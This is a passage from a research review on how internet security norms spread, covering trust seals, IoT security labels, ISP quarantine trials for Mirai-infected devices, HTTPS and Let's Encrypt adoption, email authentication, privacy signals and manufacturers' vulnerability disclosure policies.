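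BBBOnLine, a stricter certifier, did better. It required membership of a local Better Business Bureau and a satisfactory record on complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, but the sample is too small to establish that its members were safer than other sites. BBBOnLine issued only 631 certificates in all and later closed the programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both accounts may be accurate, because the two companies checked different things. For example, a site could send its registered users hundreds of emails a week and still satisfy TRUSTe's rules. Edelman's result is strong evidence that the seal misled visitors who took it as a sign of general good conduct, but weaker evidence about privacy,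 which is what TRUSTe certified.

### Labels in hypothetical shops

If buyers don't pay for security because they can't tell how secure a product is, a label that tells them should change what they choose. Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* with a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between imaginary products and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature is worth to them.

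The products were security cameras, smart televisions, thermostats and wearable devices. In each choice, participants could pick one of three versions of a device or buy none. The versions differed in price, functions and whether they had a label. The camera, for example, cost between £99.99 and £139.99. Each participant saw one of seven labels. Three were grades (A, D or G) in the style of an energy label, one was a seal of approval, and three gave information such as how long security support would last and whether the device shared personal data.

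Participants were significantly more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. They would generally pay most for better functions, but for two of the labels they would pay as much for security as for functions. Their written answers suggested that the labels did not give them a false sense of security, a common worry about seals.

These results support Akerlof's explanation, since participants were willing to pay for quality once they could see it. But they spent no money, and the experiment showed the label directly beside the price, whereas a hurried shopper might never look at it. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that intentions account for only about a third of actual behaviour. Shops also stock cheap insecure products. Bucknall and colleagues note that people may take the price of an insecure product as their reference point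 and refuse to pay extra for a secure one, though they would have paid the extra if there had been no cheaper option.

Other surveys point the same way and have the same weakness. *Security Update Labels* (2019) describes interviews with 24 users and a survey of 200 people, neither of which asked participants to buy anything. The survey respondents rated security and privacy as important in a home camera or thermostat but not in a smart toothbrush. *Caveat (IoT) Emptor* (2023) describes a survey of 180 people who were willing to pay a substantial premium for devices with better security and privacy. The toothbrush result suggests that a label gives buyers no reason to pay for a safer device if they see little danger to themselves from a hacked one, even if it could harm somebody else.

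Label design also matters. Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, showed four designs to 500 people choosing light bulbs, cameras and thermostats. At first, participants thought that labels with more information would serve them better. After using the labels to compare products, they moved towards designs that took less effort to read. Relying only on a survey of which label people prefer could therefore lead to choosing the wrong one.

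Edelman's finding also applies to label schemes. The more a label influences buyers, the more a manufacturer with a poor product gains from having it, so an influential label needs better checks on manufacturers. Johnson and colleagues assigned the labels themselves, so they could not observe which companies would apply for one. Some governments now run label schemes, which can provide evidence on that.

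### Warnings and notices

Warnings reach people when they are about to take a risk. *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research on them. Egelman and Schechter found that changing the text and background colour of browser warnings about phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, didn't affect whether people obeyed. Akhawe and Felt found that warnings about phishing and malware sites were effective in practice. Both findings can be true, since a warning that interrupts people may work in any colour. In a study of warnings on PDF downloads, some participants ignored them because of earlier false alarms, and others because they didn't know that a PDF could contain a virus.

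Browser warnings mostly concern harm to the person who sees them, so experiments on them don't test whether people will act to protect strangers. The experiments also don't measure how a warning affects a website owner who loses visitors because of it. That pressure on owners may matter more for a web standard than the visitor's choice.

Notices to the owners of vulnerable or hacked servers have had mixed results. In the trials that Rodríguez and colleagues review, detailed notices led to more repairs than brief ones, and contacting a website's administrator directly made a cleanup much more likely. Notices about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, led owners to patch more servers. But two trials that sent notices to thousands of domains found very low repair rates, and in another trial the sender's reputation made no difference. A notice can help an owner who didn't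 know about a problem, but it does little if the owner never reads it or has no reason to care.

*Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019) compared email with quarantine as ways to notify an internet provider's customers that they were running servers attackers could use to flood other people's websites with traffic. The provider quarantined some customers by restricting their internet access and showing them a page about the problem. Of the quarantined customers, 87% fixed the fault, compared with 76% of those who received only an email. More than half of the customers who received no notice also appeared to fix it, partly because many vulnerable servers were online only briefly. The email therefore does not account for the whole 76%.

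### The Dutch quarantine experiment

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019) is the best test of whether people will fix a device that mainly harms others. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues worked with a Dutch internet provider with several million customers to study those whose devices had joined the Mirai botnet. From November 2017 to April 2018 they randomly assigned 123 of these customers to three groups. One group was quarantined, another received only an email, and the control group heard nothing for 14 days.

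Quarantined customers could reach only 41 approved websites, such as webmail, online banking and antivirus suppliers. If they tried to open any other page, they saw a notice about the infection with steps for removing it. Customers could release themselves at once by filling in a form about what they had done, but they lost this option after two quarantines within 30 days. The provider released anyone still in quarantine after 30 days.

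To track infections, the researchers used reports from a security organisation, decoy devices that attract attacks, and a block of unused internet addresses that records scanning by infected machines. Because an infected device can go quiet for a few days, they watched for a further 21 days and counted a customer as still infected if any sign of infection reappeared.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
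|---|---|---|---|
| No notice (randomised) | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email only (randomised) | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine (randomised) | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Quarantine with an older notice, June to October 2017 | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Cheaper subsidiary brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Only the first three groups were part of the experiment. Quarantine beat no notice by about 18 percentage points, a statistically significant difference, but with so few customers the true gap could be anywhere from roughly 3 to 33 points. Email had no detectable effect. The older quarantine notice used more technical language but produced similar results to the new one, so the wording may not have mattered.

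The cleanup rate without any notice was high partly because Mirai usually disappears when a device restarts, so people remove it by accident. Business customers probably restart their devices less often, which would fit their lower cleanup rate. But restarting doesn't fix the weak password that let Mirai in. In the laboratory, most of the seven vulnerable devices tested caught the infection again within an hour of restarting. Yet only 5 of the 97 customers from the earlier quarantine period showed signs of infection during the following five months. Çetin and colleagues could not explain the difference.

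The result fits the theory of third-party harm. An infected camera does its owner little harm, but losing most of the internet does a lot, so quarantine works like a penalty that gives the owner a reason to fix a problem that mainly affects other people. Quarantine may also have worked partly by getting people's attention. Among the customers interviewed later, all 18 in the quarantine group remembered the notice, compared with 8 of the 16 who had received only an email. A trial that forced everyone to read the notice but restricted only some connections could separate the two effects.

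Customers often acted effectively without understanding the problem. About a third of those in quarantine told the provider that they had run antivirus software on a computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. But around 40% disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who received an email. Disconnecting works, but the customer loses the use of the device.

Rodríguez and colleagues examined what customers actually did, in a second randomised trial with 177 Mirai-infected customers of a Dutch provider and its subsidiary. They again compared quarantine, email and no immediate notice. The notice asked for five steps:

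1. Identify the smart devices on the home network.
2. Change their passwords.
3. Restart them.
4. Reset the router to its factory settings.
5. Change the router's password.

The steps had to be general because the provider could not tell which device was infected.

In a telephone survey of 95 of the customers, 92% of those who had received a notice reported taking at least one step, but only 24% had taken all five. Taking all five raised the probability of a successful cleanup by 32%, while other malware competing for devices on the same network lowered it by 54%. Receiving a notice had a larger effect than the number of steps taken. The answers are self-reported, and customers who agreed to the survey may have been more diligent than the rest. Even so, the result counts against standards that rely on owners to follow instructions, because most people will take some of the steps but not all.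 A manufacturer can remove several of them by shipping each device with a unique password.

Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether customers bought safer devices afterwards or whether manufacturers noticed. The method also works only if a restart removes the malware. Çetin and colleagues saw early signs that attackers were finding ways to make malware survive a restart.

The main obstacle to wider use is the provider's incentives. In the first experiment, more than half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, against 7.5% of the email group, and the provider pays for those calls. Some customers who ran small businesses from home complained of lost income, and a few threatened to leave. *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT* (Sombatruang, Caulfield and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 27 providers and 328 device owners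 in Japan and found that neither group made the security of connected devices a priority. The owners said they would pay for better monitoring and filtering, though this too was only a survey answer. The providers wanted to help but struggled to win their executives' support, and they wanted more public recognition for their work. Quarantining customers costs the provider money but mostly benefits other people's websites, so the provider has much the same reason to hold back as the camera's manufacturer.

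## Measurements of the web: how security norms spread

The models in the previous section predict that a security measure spreads when someone makes it very cheap and easy to adopt, or puts those without it at a disadvantage. The web is a good place to test this because outsiders can check whether a site uses HTTPS. HTTPS took about twenty years to reach almost all browsing, and several other internet security norms have spread much less.

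### How to count encrypted websites

Scanning software can try every address in IPv4, the internet's older numbering system, and record which machines answer over HTTPS. These scans cover the smallest sites as well as the largest. But they also count abandoned websites, hobbyists' machines and home devices that nobody visits with a browser, which makes HTTPS uptake look low.

Researchers can instead test a list of popular sites. The result depends on who compiled the list and how long it is, because larger sites adopted HTTPS earlier.

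Browser telemetry, the usage statistics that browsers send to their makers, comes closest to measuring what people experience. It gives most weight to the few sites people visit most, and it leaves out what they do in phone apps. It also covers only users who share their data. Chrome users do so unless they opt out, but in 2017 only 0.7% of Firefox users had opted in.

Felt, Barnes and colleagues used all of these methods in February 2017 for *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*. The table gives their results for servers. A site uses HTTPS "by default" if it redirects visitors who arrive over plain HTTP.

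| What they tested | Offers HTTPS | Uses HTTPS by default |
|---|---|---|
| 101 million server addresses | 10% | Not measured |
| About a million sites on the Alexa popularity list | 40% | 10% |
| Alexa's top 100 sites | 87% | 23% |
| Google's list of 100 popular sites | 54% | 44% |

Even among the most popular sites, about half still defaulted to plain HTTP. Alexa's and Google's lists of 100 sites give different results largely because Google left its own sites off its list, while Alexa's top 100 included twenty of them. Those twenty all offered HTTPS but failed the test for default use, because google.com sent visitors to another plain HTTP address first.

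Telemetry from the same month gave higher figures. HTTPS accounted for 63% of page loads in Chrome on Windows in the United States, or 77% if movements within a page, such as opening a friend's profile on Facebook, are included. Browsing habits also affect the share. Suppose two people search on Google, which is encrypted, and each read nine unencrypted results. If one opens every result in a new tab, HTTPS makes up one in ten of that person's page loads. If the other returns to the results page each time, HTTPS makes up about half.

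For uptake, the lists of sites are the better measure. Page loads are a better guide to how many people the norm protects.

### HTTPS from 2000 to 2026

For years after the IETF published HTTPS in 2000, few sites used it except to take payments and protect logins. Its early growth came from decisions by a few large companies. *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018), an analysis of web traffic logs, shows a rise in encrypted traffic from YouTube's move to HTTPS in 2014. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for millions of sites, began offering HTTPS to all its customers late that year, and Wikipedia switched in 2015. By June 2016 only about 13% of the domains in the logs had adopted HTTPS even in part. The top 20 domains carried about 85% of the encrypted data, and Google and Facebook alone carried about 65%.

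HTTPS spread much faster across page loads than across sites. In Chrome, the HTTPS share of page loads was 30–45% in 2015 and reached 95–99% around 2020, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). Researchers scanned 1.16 million popular sites in September 2019 for *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security* (2021), and 678,000 of them, or 58%, returned a page over HTTPS with a valid certificate. That share is somewhat lower because nearly a tenth of the site names on their list no longer led anywhere.

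The HTTPS share in Chrome has barely changed since 2020. The share in Firefox is lower. It rose from below 30% to around 80% worldwide in about five years and stayed there, according to the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG, 2025), a nonprofit that issues free certificates under the name Let's Encrypt. In the United States it is close to 95%. Some of the remaining plain HTTP comes from private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, for which a trusted certificate is hard to get. When Thompson and colleagues excluded these addresses, the HTTPS share in Chrome rose from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows.

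The starting figure is also uncertain. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025), by ISRG's director, gives it as 39% of page loads, while ISRG's account of the Firefox data gives it as "below 30%". The choice of figure changes the size of the rise by about ten points but not its shape.

In the newest measurements, HTTPS use is close to 100%. In the 2025 crawl by HTTP Archive (2025), 98.8% of requests from mobile pages used HTTPS. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives 98.9% for requests from people. For a period matched with the previous year, it gives 98.6% for people, 87.8% for automated programs and 94.6% overall. China is the outlier, at 86.8%. These figures count requests, and one page can make hundreds, so they are a poor measure of HTTPS use on small sites that few people visit.

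### Free certificates and hosting companies

Before Let's Encrypt, encrypting a site was expensive and awkward. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) found in *Let's Encrypt* that the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 for a one-year, single-domain certificate in 2015. The site's owner had to generate a key, prove control of the domain, wait for the certificate and configure the server, often by copying commands from a tutorial. In usability studies, installation alone often took administrators more than an hour. Owners had to repeat the work every year or so, and about 20% of certificates lapsed before renewal.

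Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015 and automated the whole process. A program on the server requests a certificate and must pass a test that only someone in control of the domain could pass, such as placing a particular file on the site. Let's Encrypt then issues the certificate for free. Certificates last only 90 days, which pushes owners to automate renewal as well. By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates covering 223 million domain names. In January 2026 it served 60.7% of all websites, according to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let's Encrypt for websites* (2026).

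Counting certificates overstates uptake, because many owners get one and never install it. Manousis, Ragsdale and colleagues (2016) found in *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* that only 54% of domains used the certificates they had obtained. For *No domain left behind*, Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues (2016) scanned 25,000 certified names in November 2016 and found the certificate in place on 63%, which they treat as a minimum. Another 11% were using a certificate from a different authority. Certificate counts also ignore how much traffic each site gets. Unmitigated Risk, a blog on web certificates, puts Let's Encrypt's share of all certificates at 46.1% but ranks it only third by use in Firefox, since many of its sites get few visitors.

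Let's Encrypt probably made the most difference for those small sites. Aertsen and colleagues found that 98% of the domains it certified in its first year were outside Alexa's top million. A Mozilla engineer's analysis, which Manousis and colleagues cite, found that 90.4% of the domains using Let's Encrypt had never had a web certificate before.

But the owners of these small sites often did not choose encryption themselves. Three companies that host websites (WordPress.com's owner Automattic, OVH and Shopify) turned it on for their customers, and together they accounted for 47% of the domains that Let's Encrypt had certified by September 2016.

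*HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) gives the best evidence on why small sites adopted HTTPS. The researchers scanned the Alexa top million sites in August 2017 and found that 60% of the top 10,000 supported HTTPS, compared with 45% of the rest. A site's age, the date of its last update and its server software barely predicted whether it supported HTTPS. Small sites running Apache and NGINX, the two most common server programs, lagged even though Let's Encrypt's free installation tool worked with both.

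The hosting company did matter. Among sites outside the top 10,000, 80.6% of those on Cloudflare supported HTTPS, compared with 23.8% of those on GoDaddy and 25.4% of self-hosted sites. To see why, Mirian and colleagues signed up as ordinary customers. Cloudflare and OVH turned on HTTPS for free for every new site. GoDaddy's cheapest website builder did not offer it, and its standard hosting charged $75 for a certificate.

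| Host | Small sites with HTTPS | What a new customer got |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 80.6% | Free and automatic |
| Google | 59.2% | Free, automatic on some services |
| OVH | 49.2% | Free and automatic |
| Hetzner | 42.8% | Free on request |
| GoDaddy | 23.8% | Extra charge on most plans |

OVH did everything that Cloudflare did but reached only 49%, perhaps because older sites had stayed on earlier settings. People who choose Cloudflare may also already care more about security. Even so, the evidence suggests that a free tool achieves less than a free default. As in the earlier example of ten firms, the size of the saving matters, and a hosting company that encrypts its customers' sites saves them almost all the expense and effort, including the effort of finding out that the problem exists.

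Defaults also affected how well sites followed the rules. In the September 2019 scan, researchers graded each site's encryption settings, and about half of the A grades went to sites using Cloudflare's standard configuration. In 2013, by contrast, only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured, according to a survey that Aas and colleagues cite.

### Browser warnings and defaults

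Browser makers raised the cost of plain HTTP in small steps over about a decade.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Google's search engine gives HTTPS sites a slight advantage in ranking |
| Early 2017 | Chrome and Firefox warn users who enter passwords or card numbers on HTTP pages |
| July 2018 | Chrome labels every HTTP page "Not secure" |
| 2022 | Chrome offers an optional setting that warns before any HTTP connection |
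| 2026, before October | Google turns the setting on for more than a billion users of Chrome's enhanced protection mode |
| October 2026 | Google turns it on for all Chrome users, for public sites |

The October 2026 change is much stronger than the label. Chrome now shows a prompt before it makes an insecure connection, and the user has to choose to continue. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the label fell short. Users often overlook it. It never appears when an HTTP address immediately redirects to an HTTPS one, though an attacker can interfere at that moment. It also appears only after the connection, when the data is already exposed.

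Google waited until few sites would trigger the prompt. DeBlasio and colleagues write that while plain HTTP was common, the label was the strongest warning a browser could give without spoiling the user's experience. In a 2025 trial, the median user saw fewer than one prompt a week. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* that once the change reached everyone, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no prompts in a given week, and fewer than 1% saw three or more. A gatekeeper that had tried this in 2015, when more than half of page loads were unencrypted, would have driven its users to another browser.

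Google can move faster with certificates, because every public HTTPS site needs one that Chrome accepts. On 3 December 2026 it announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will reject certificates from authorities that sign with a common type of cryptographic key, ECDSA P-256. Visitors to the affected sites will see a full-page warning. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) links the change to a faster move towards cryptography that can resist quantum computers. Site owners got less than four months' notice, much less time than a formal committee needs to change a standard.

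### How far the data can separate the causes

Bucknall and colleagues credit the spread of HTTPS to Let's Encrypt, browser warnings and the US government's 2016 deadline for federal websites. All three arrived within about two years of one another, so the overall adoption curve cannot show their relative importance.

The timing does rule out some simple explanations. Encrypted traffic was already growing in 2014, before any of the three. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency had set off what Aertsen and colleagues call an "encryption rush." The share of Google's 100 popular sites that used HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% between February 2016 and February 2017, mostly before browsers began their warnings. Free certificates can't explain much of that rise, since companies of this size could easily afford to pay for them. Felt and colleagues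 attribute it to public demand and to new browser features that work only over HTTPS. The companies may also have been preparing for warnings that browser makers had already announced, in which case the browser makers contributed to the rise.

The evidence that free certificates helped spread HTTPS is stronger for small sites. The share of the Alexa top million sites that offered HTTPS rose from 30% to 40% between April 2016 and February 2017, and differences between hosting companies suggest that price and automation helped drive the increase. Browser pressure could also have contributed by persuading hosting companies to act.

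The federal mandate is the hardest to credit with the worldwide rise. Federal sites are a tiny part of the web, and the earlier card-payment rule shows that a mandate on one group doesn't necessarily spread to others. The mandate may have encouraged suppliers or other governments, but worldwide averages can't be used to detect such an effect.

HTTPS use also varied by country. In February 2017, 36% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS in Japan, against 63% in the United States, although the same browser and free certificates were available in both countries. Popular Japanese sites lagged only slightly behind others in offering HTTPS. Felt and colleagues suggest that a few very large sites may account for much of the gap.

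The last few percent of traffic stayed on plain HTTP after 2020, even though free certificates and the "Not secure" label were both in place. When Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for most of it, they found that switching was often not especially hard but had not received attention. Many sites used HTTP only for an instant redirect, so visitors never saw the label and it put no pressure on the site owners. The October 2026 prompt appears even for these redirects, so whether plain HTTP falls over the next year will be a better test of browser pressure than anything in the 2010s.

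Different forces probably led different sites to encrypt. Large platforms did so for their own reasons, which encrypted most page loads. Free automation brought in small sites, mainly through hosting companies. Browser pressure probably matters most for sites that still don't encrypt.

### Routing, addresses and names

Security norms have spread slowly in the rest of the internet's infrastructure, where no browser sits between users and the system. DNSSEC adoption is still below 10 percent.

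Routing security has done better. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and the original system had no way to check these announcements, so one network could claim another's traffic by mistake or on purpose. Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed record of which network may announce it. Bucknall and colleagues put its coverage at about 50%, a level it reached only recently. A signed record protects its holder only if other networks check it and discard false announcements, so coverage overstates protection. Because a few very large networks carry much of the world's traffic, each one that starts checking protects many others.

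Forged return addresses are a purer case of harm to strangers. Attackers put them on their data to flood victims with traffic that is hard to trace, exploiting a weakness that Bellovin described in 1989. A network can stop its own customers from doing this by discarding outgoing data whose return address does not belong to the network. The IETF recommended this filtering in May 2000, the same month it published HTTPS. But the network bears the expense of filtering, and the benefit goes to victims elsewhere.

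In 2019, nineteen years after the recommendation, Matthew Luckie and colleagues reported that at least a quarter of the networks tested by the Spoofer project did not filter. The project relies on volunteers who run a test program on their own connections. They are not a random sample, and people who install such a tool may well be on better-run networks than most, in which case the true share would be higher. Luckie and colleagues also contacted networks that failed the test and got 352 blocks of addresses fixed, but about ten times as many remained open.

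### Email in 2024

Most email receivers, like Bob in the earlier example, could not reject unsigned mail without losing contacts. By 2015 all the technical parts were available. A domain can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail (SPF), sign its messages (DKIM), and tell receivers what to do with mail that fails these checks (DMARC).

In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that they would enforce these measures from February 2024. Anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses would need all three. Google first delayed some of the mail that did not comply, then began rejecting a share of it in April. Very few businesses can do without their Gmail customers, so the two companies could do what Bob could not do alone. Google later reported that 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages were sent to Gmail users in 2024, a drop of 65%.

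That is a very large change for one year, and the timing makes the rule its most likely cause. The evidence is not conclusive, though. Google made the rule, ran the mail system and counted the results, and it published only totals, without comparing senders just above and just below the 5,000-message threshold. A few huge senders could account for much of the fall. The rule also required little, since a domain can comply with a DMARC policy of "none", which asks receivers to take no action against forgeries and so can leave the domain's name easy to misuse.

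### Privacy signals that nobody enforced

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) let websites state their privacy policies in a format browsers could read. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's standards, published it in April 2002. Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6, then the dominant browser, blocked some cookies from sites that had no short P3P statement, which gave sites a reason to supply one. But the browser did not check whether the statement was true.

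In 2010 Pedro Leon, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues examined the short statements on 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them, about a third. Thousands of sites had copied the same invalid text, which was shared online as a way to get past the cookie blocking. TRUSTe, the seal company in Edelman's study, had certified 134 of the sites with errors. The number of sites with statements therefore overstated how many were using the standard correctly.

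Do Not Track, simpler still, was a browser signal asking sites not to follow the user from one site to another. The major browsers began adding it in 2011. A W3C group spent more than seven years trying to agree on what a site should do when it received the signal, and closed in January 2019 without a finished standard. When Microsoft decided in 2012 to turn the signal on by default, advertising groups said they would ignore it because it no longer showed a user's own choice. Mozilla removed the setting from Firefox in early 2025.

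Both signals depended on companies acting against their own revenue. A browser can check encryption on every connection, but it cannot check what a company does with data after collecting it. A similar signal, Global Privacy Control, now has California law behind it, which at least gives regulators the power to investigate.

### Disclosure deadlines and patch times

Security researchers have no legal power over software makers, but they can put pressure on them by reporting a flaw privately and saying when they will publish it. The maker then has to fix the flaw by that date or leave its customers exposed once it is public.

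In a 2010 study, Ashish Arora and colleagues used records from CERT, a US centre that coordinates reports of flaws, and the security website SecurityFocus to test whether software makers fix flaws sooner once they are public. After a flaw became public, a maker that had not yet fixed it was nearly two and a half times as likely as before to release a fix at any given moment. Makers also fixed severe flaws sooner. Flaws that become public may differ from those that stay private in ways the records do not capture, so the true effect could be smaller.

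Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix the flaws it reports. Ryan Schoen found in a 2022 review that makers had fixed 93.4% of the 376 flaws reported under this deadline between 2019 and 2021. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 days in 2021. The review had no comparison group without a deadline, and most of the makers were large companies with security teams. A small camera manufacturer with no address for receiving flaw reports would probably do much worse.

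A fix also has to reach the people who need it. In 2021 Project Zero began waiting an extra 30 days before publishing details of a flaw that the maker had fixed in time, so that users could install the update. After Heartbleed, the 2014 encryption flaw that affected an estimated 24–55% of popular HTTPS sites, site owners needed to replace their certificates as well as their software, because attackers might have copied the secret keys. Research reviewed by Mirian and colleagues found that many owners were slow to replace their certificates, and that those who did often reused the vulnerable key.

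## Surveys and product tests: how connected home devices measured up

Unlike a website's use of HTTPS, a smart doorbell's security can't be checked from outside. But the device standard EN 303 645 requires makers to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, and anyone can check a maker's website for one. The longest data series on the uptake of device security rules is therefore a count of these policies. The security consultancy Copper Horse has compiled it every year since 2018 for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body.

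### Eight years of disclosure policies

Copper Horse starts from a list of large retailers around the world. Its researchers sort each shop's connected products by popularity, note who makes the best sellers, and search each maker's website for a way to report a security flaw. Every year they add new makers and remove those that have closed or stopped selling connected devices.

In 2018, only 9.7% of the device makers had a way for people to report security flaws. The share rose each year, reaching 27.1% in 2022. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) reports a share of 40.5% for 2025, or 199 of 491 makers.

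The only fall, to 24.0% in 2023, came from a change of sample. Copper Horse added 121 popular makers that year, and more than 95% of them had no policy, according to the IoT Security Foundation (2023). This implies that about 31% of the makers already on the list had a policy, so their share had risen. The original list probably leaned towards better-known brands, which would make the figures up to 2022 too high for the market as a whole.

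Copper Horse also applies a stricter test, modelled on the UK law's requirements for flaw reports. A maker passes only if it has a policy and gives some idea of when it will acknowledge and resolve a report.

| Edition | Makers checked | Have a way to report flaws | Pass the two-part test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 446 | 24.0% | 9.4% |
| 2024 | 458 | 35.6% | 21.2% |
| 2025 | 491 | 40.5% | 27.7% |

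The largest rise came in 2024, the year the UK law took effect. Neve and Rogers (2024) counted 56 more makers with a policy than the year before in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT*. Only 34 makers were new to the list, so at least 22 existing ones must have adopted a policy. Several named the UK law on their websites. Casio, which had offered no way to report flaws in 2023, added a reporting page with the law's initials in its title. Hoover, citing the law, instead closed one of its apps to new users from the day the law took effect.

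The rise slowed in 2025. Twenty-four makers on the list gained a policy and five lost theirs. At least 260 of the remaining makers had lacked one the year before, so fewer than one in ten of them adopted one during the law's first full year. Some of them do not sell in Britain, which may partly explain why so few did.

Panesar and colleagues extend the trend in a straight line and estimate that every maker will have a policy by about 2040. The previous edition estimated 2045. Neither date is a reliable forecast. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require a policy from nearly every maker that sells in the EU from December 2027, which could bring the date much closer. But new makers keep arriving, and only 16 of the 68 that joined the list in 2025 had a policy. If every established maker had a policy and newcomers kept joining as they did in 2025, the share of makers with a policy would level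 off at about 89%.

### Popular brands and the long tail

Makers of popular products do much better. Since 2022 Copper Horse has also checked the makers of the top connected products at large shops in Britain, continental Europe and the United States. In 2025, 86.4% of the makers in the British shops had a disclosure policy, against 77.3% in the European shops and 77.8% in the American ones. (Panesar and colleagues' text gives the last two figures the other way round, but their shop-by-shop counts add up to these.)

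The apparent improvement since 2024 is partly due to a change in method. In 2025 the researchers looked at no more than 15 makers per shop everywhere, a limit they had applied only in Britain in 2024.

| Shop | Makers with a policy, 2024 | Makers with a policy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Currys (UK) | 10 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| John Lewis (UK) | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Argos (UK) | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
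| Amazon UK | 7 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Best Buy (US) | 13 of 23 | 13 of 15 |
| Walmart (US) | 8 of 29 | 11 of 15 |
| El Corte Inglés (Spain) | 12 of 17 | 12 of 15 |

At Best Buy, the share of makers with a policy rose from 57% to 87%, but the number with a policy stayed the same. The share rose because the limit removed the less popular makers, which are less likely to have a policy. The American total, which rose from 45% to 78%, is therefore a poor measure of change.

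The British figures are easier to compare because the samples stayed roughly the same size. Copper Horse has checked Amazon UK, Currys and John Lewis since 2023, and their combined share rose from 56% that year to 69% in 2024 and 87% in 2025. The European shops' share was almost the same in 2023, at 57%, but had risen only to 61% by 2024, even though the researchers had not yet limited the sample there. This is consistent with an effect of the UK law, which binds retailers as well as makers, though three shops are a small sample.

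In its 2024 report *Who Ya’ Gonna Call?*, the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports found a similar pattern among 75 makers of popular devices. Of these, 72% had a security contact and 66% had a formal policy. Staff also wrote to each company, so they could count contacts that a website search would miss.

That leaves many small sellers, some of them almost impossible to identify. On Walmart's website, Copper Horse's researchers found a vehicle tracker with no brand name and another device whose supposed maker appeared to sell trousers. Policies are also more common for some types of product than others. Seven of the eight television makers on the list have one, but only a third of the makers of security devices do, and a fifth of those in health and fitness.

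*Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study by two research firms for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), shows how easily such products reach buyers. It lists 416 brands on sale in the UK. Online marketplaces such as Amazon carried 88% of them, and physical shops carried 45%.

Nobody has good figures for how many devices each maker sells. The share of makers with a policy probably understates the share of buyers who have a device from one of them, much as the share of websites using HTTPS understated how much browsing it protected. But an attacker can build a botnet from unpopular devices if enough of them are vulnerable.

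### What manufacturers told the UK government

DSIT mainly wanted to find out how ready manufacturers were for the law. Interviewers telephoned them between January and March 2024, shortly before the law took effect. The researchers had hoped for up to 150 interviews but got responses from only 33 of the 394 manufacturers they had identified. Many companies published no useful contact details, and some feared the consequences of admitting that they did not comply.

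Because the response was so poor, the researchers also searched the websites of 70 manufacturers for evidence of compliance.

| Duty under the UK law | Said they met it for all products (33 interviewed) | Clear evidence online (70 checked) | Partial evidence online (70 checked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No universal default passwords | 52% | 21% | 24% |
| A way to report flaws | 58% | 26% | 6% |
| A stated period of security updates | 27% | 9% | 10% |

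The second row is the fairest comparison, because the law requires manufacturers to publish this information. More than half of the manufacturers interviewed said they had done so for all their products, but the researchers found clear evidence on only about a quarter of the websites. The companies in the two groups differed, and those willing to be interviewed were probably better prepared than most. The gap for passwords means less, since a manufacturer can comply without mentioning passwords on its website.

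The duty to publish an update period was the hardest to meet, although it requires only a date. Manufacturers said it was difficult to make suppliers commit to supporting the components and software they provide for a fixed time. Others misunderstood the rule. One argued that it could not give an end date because it intended to support its products indefinitely, but the law requires only a minimum period.

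Of the 33 manufacturers, 23 said that distributors or retailers had contacted them about proof of compliance. This pressure began before the regulator could act, and it may help explain the good results at Currys and Argos. Of the 31 manufacturers that answered a question about the law's effects, seven expected to sell non-compliant products outside the UK, and six expected to have to dispose of some.

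DSIT also asked about the ten areas of EN 303 645 that the law leaves out. The share of manufacturers who said all their products met the standard varied by area. It was highest, at 85%, for making devices easy to install and maintain, and lowest, at 48%, for storing sensitive security data, such as keys, safely on the device. These are the broadest figures on uptake of the full standard, but they rely on what 33 companies reported, and nobody tested the products.

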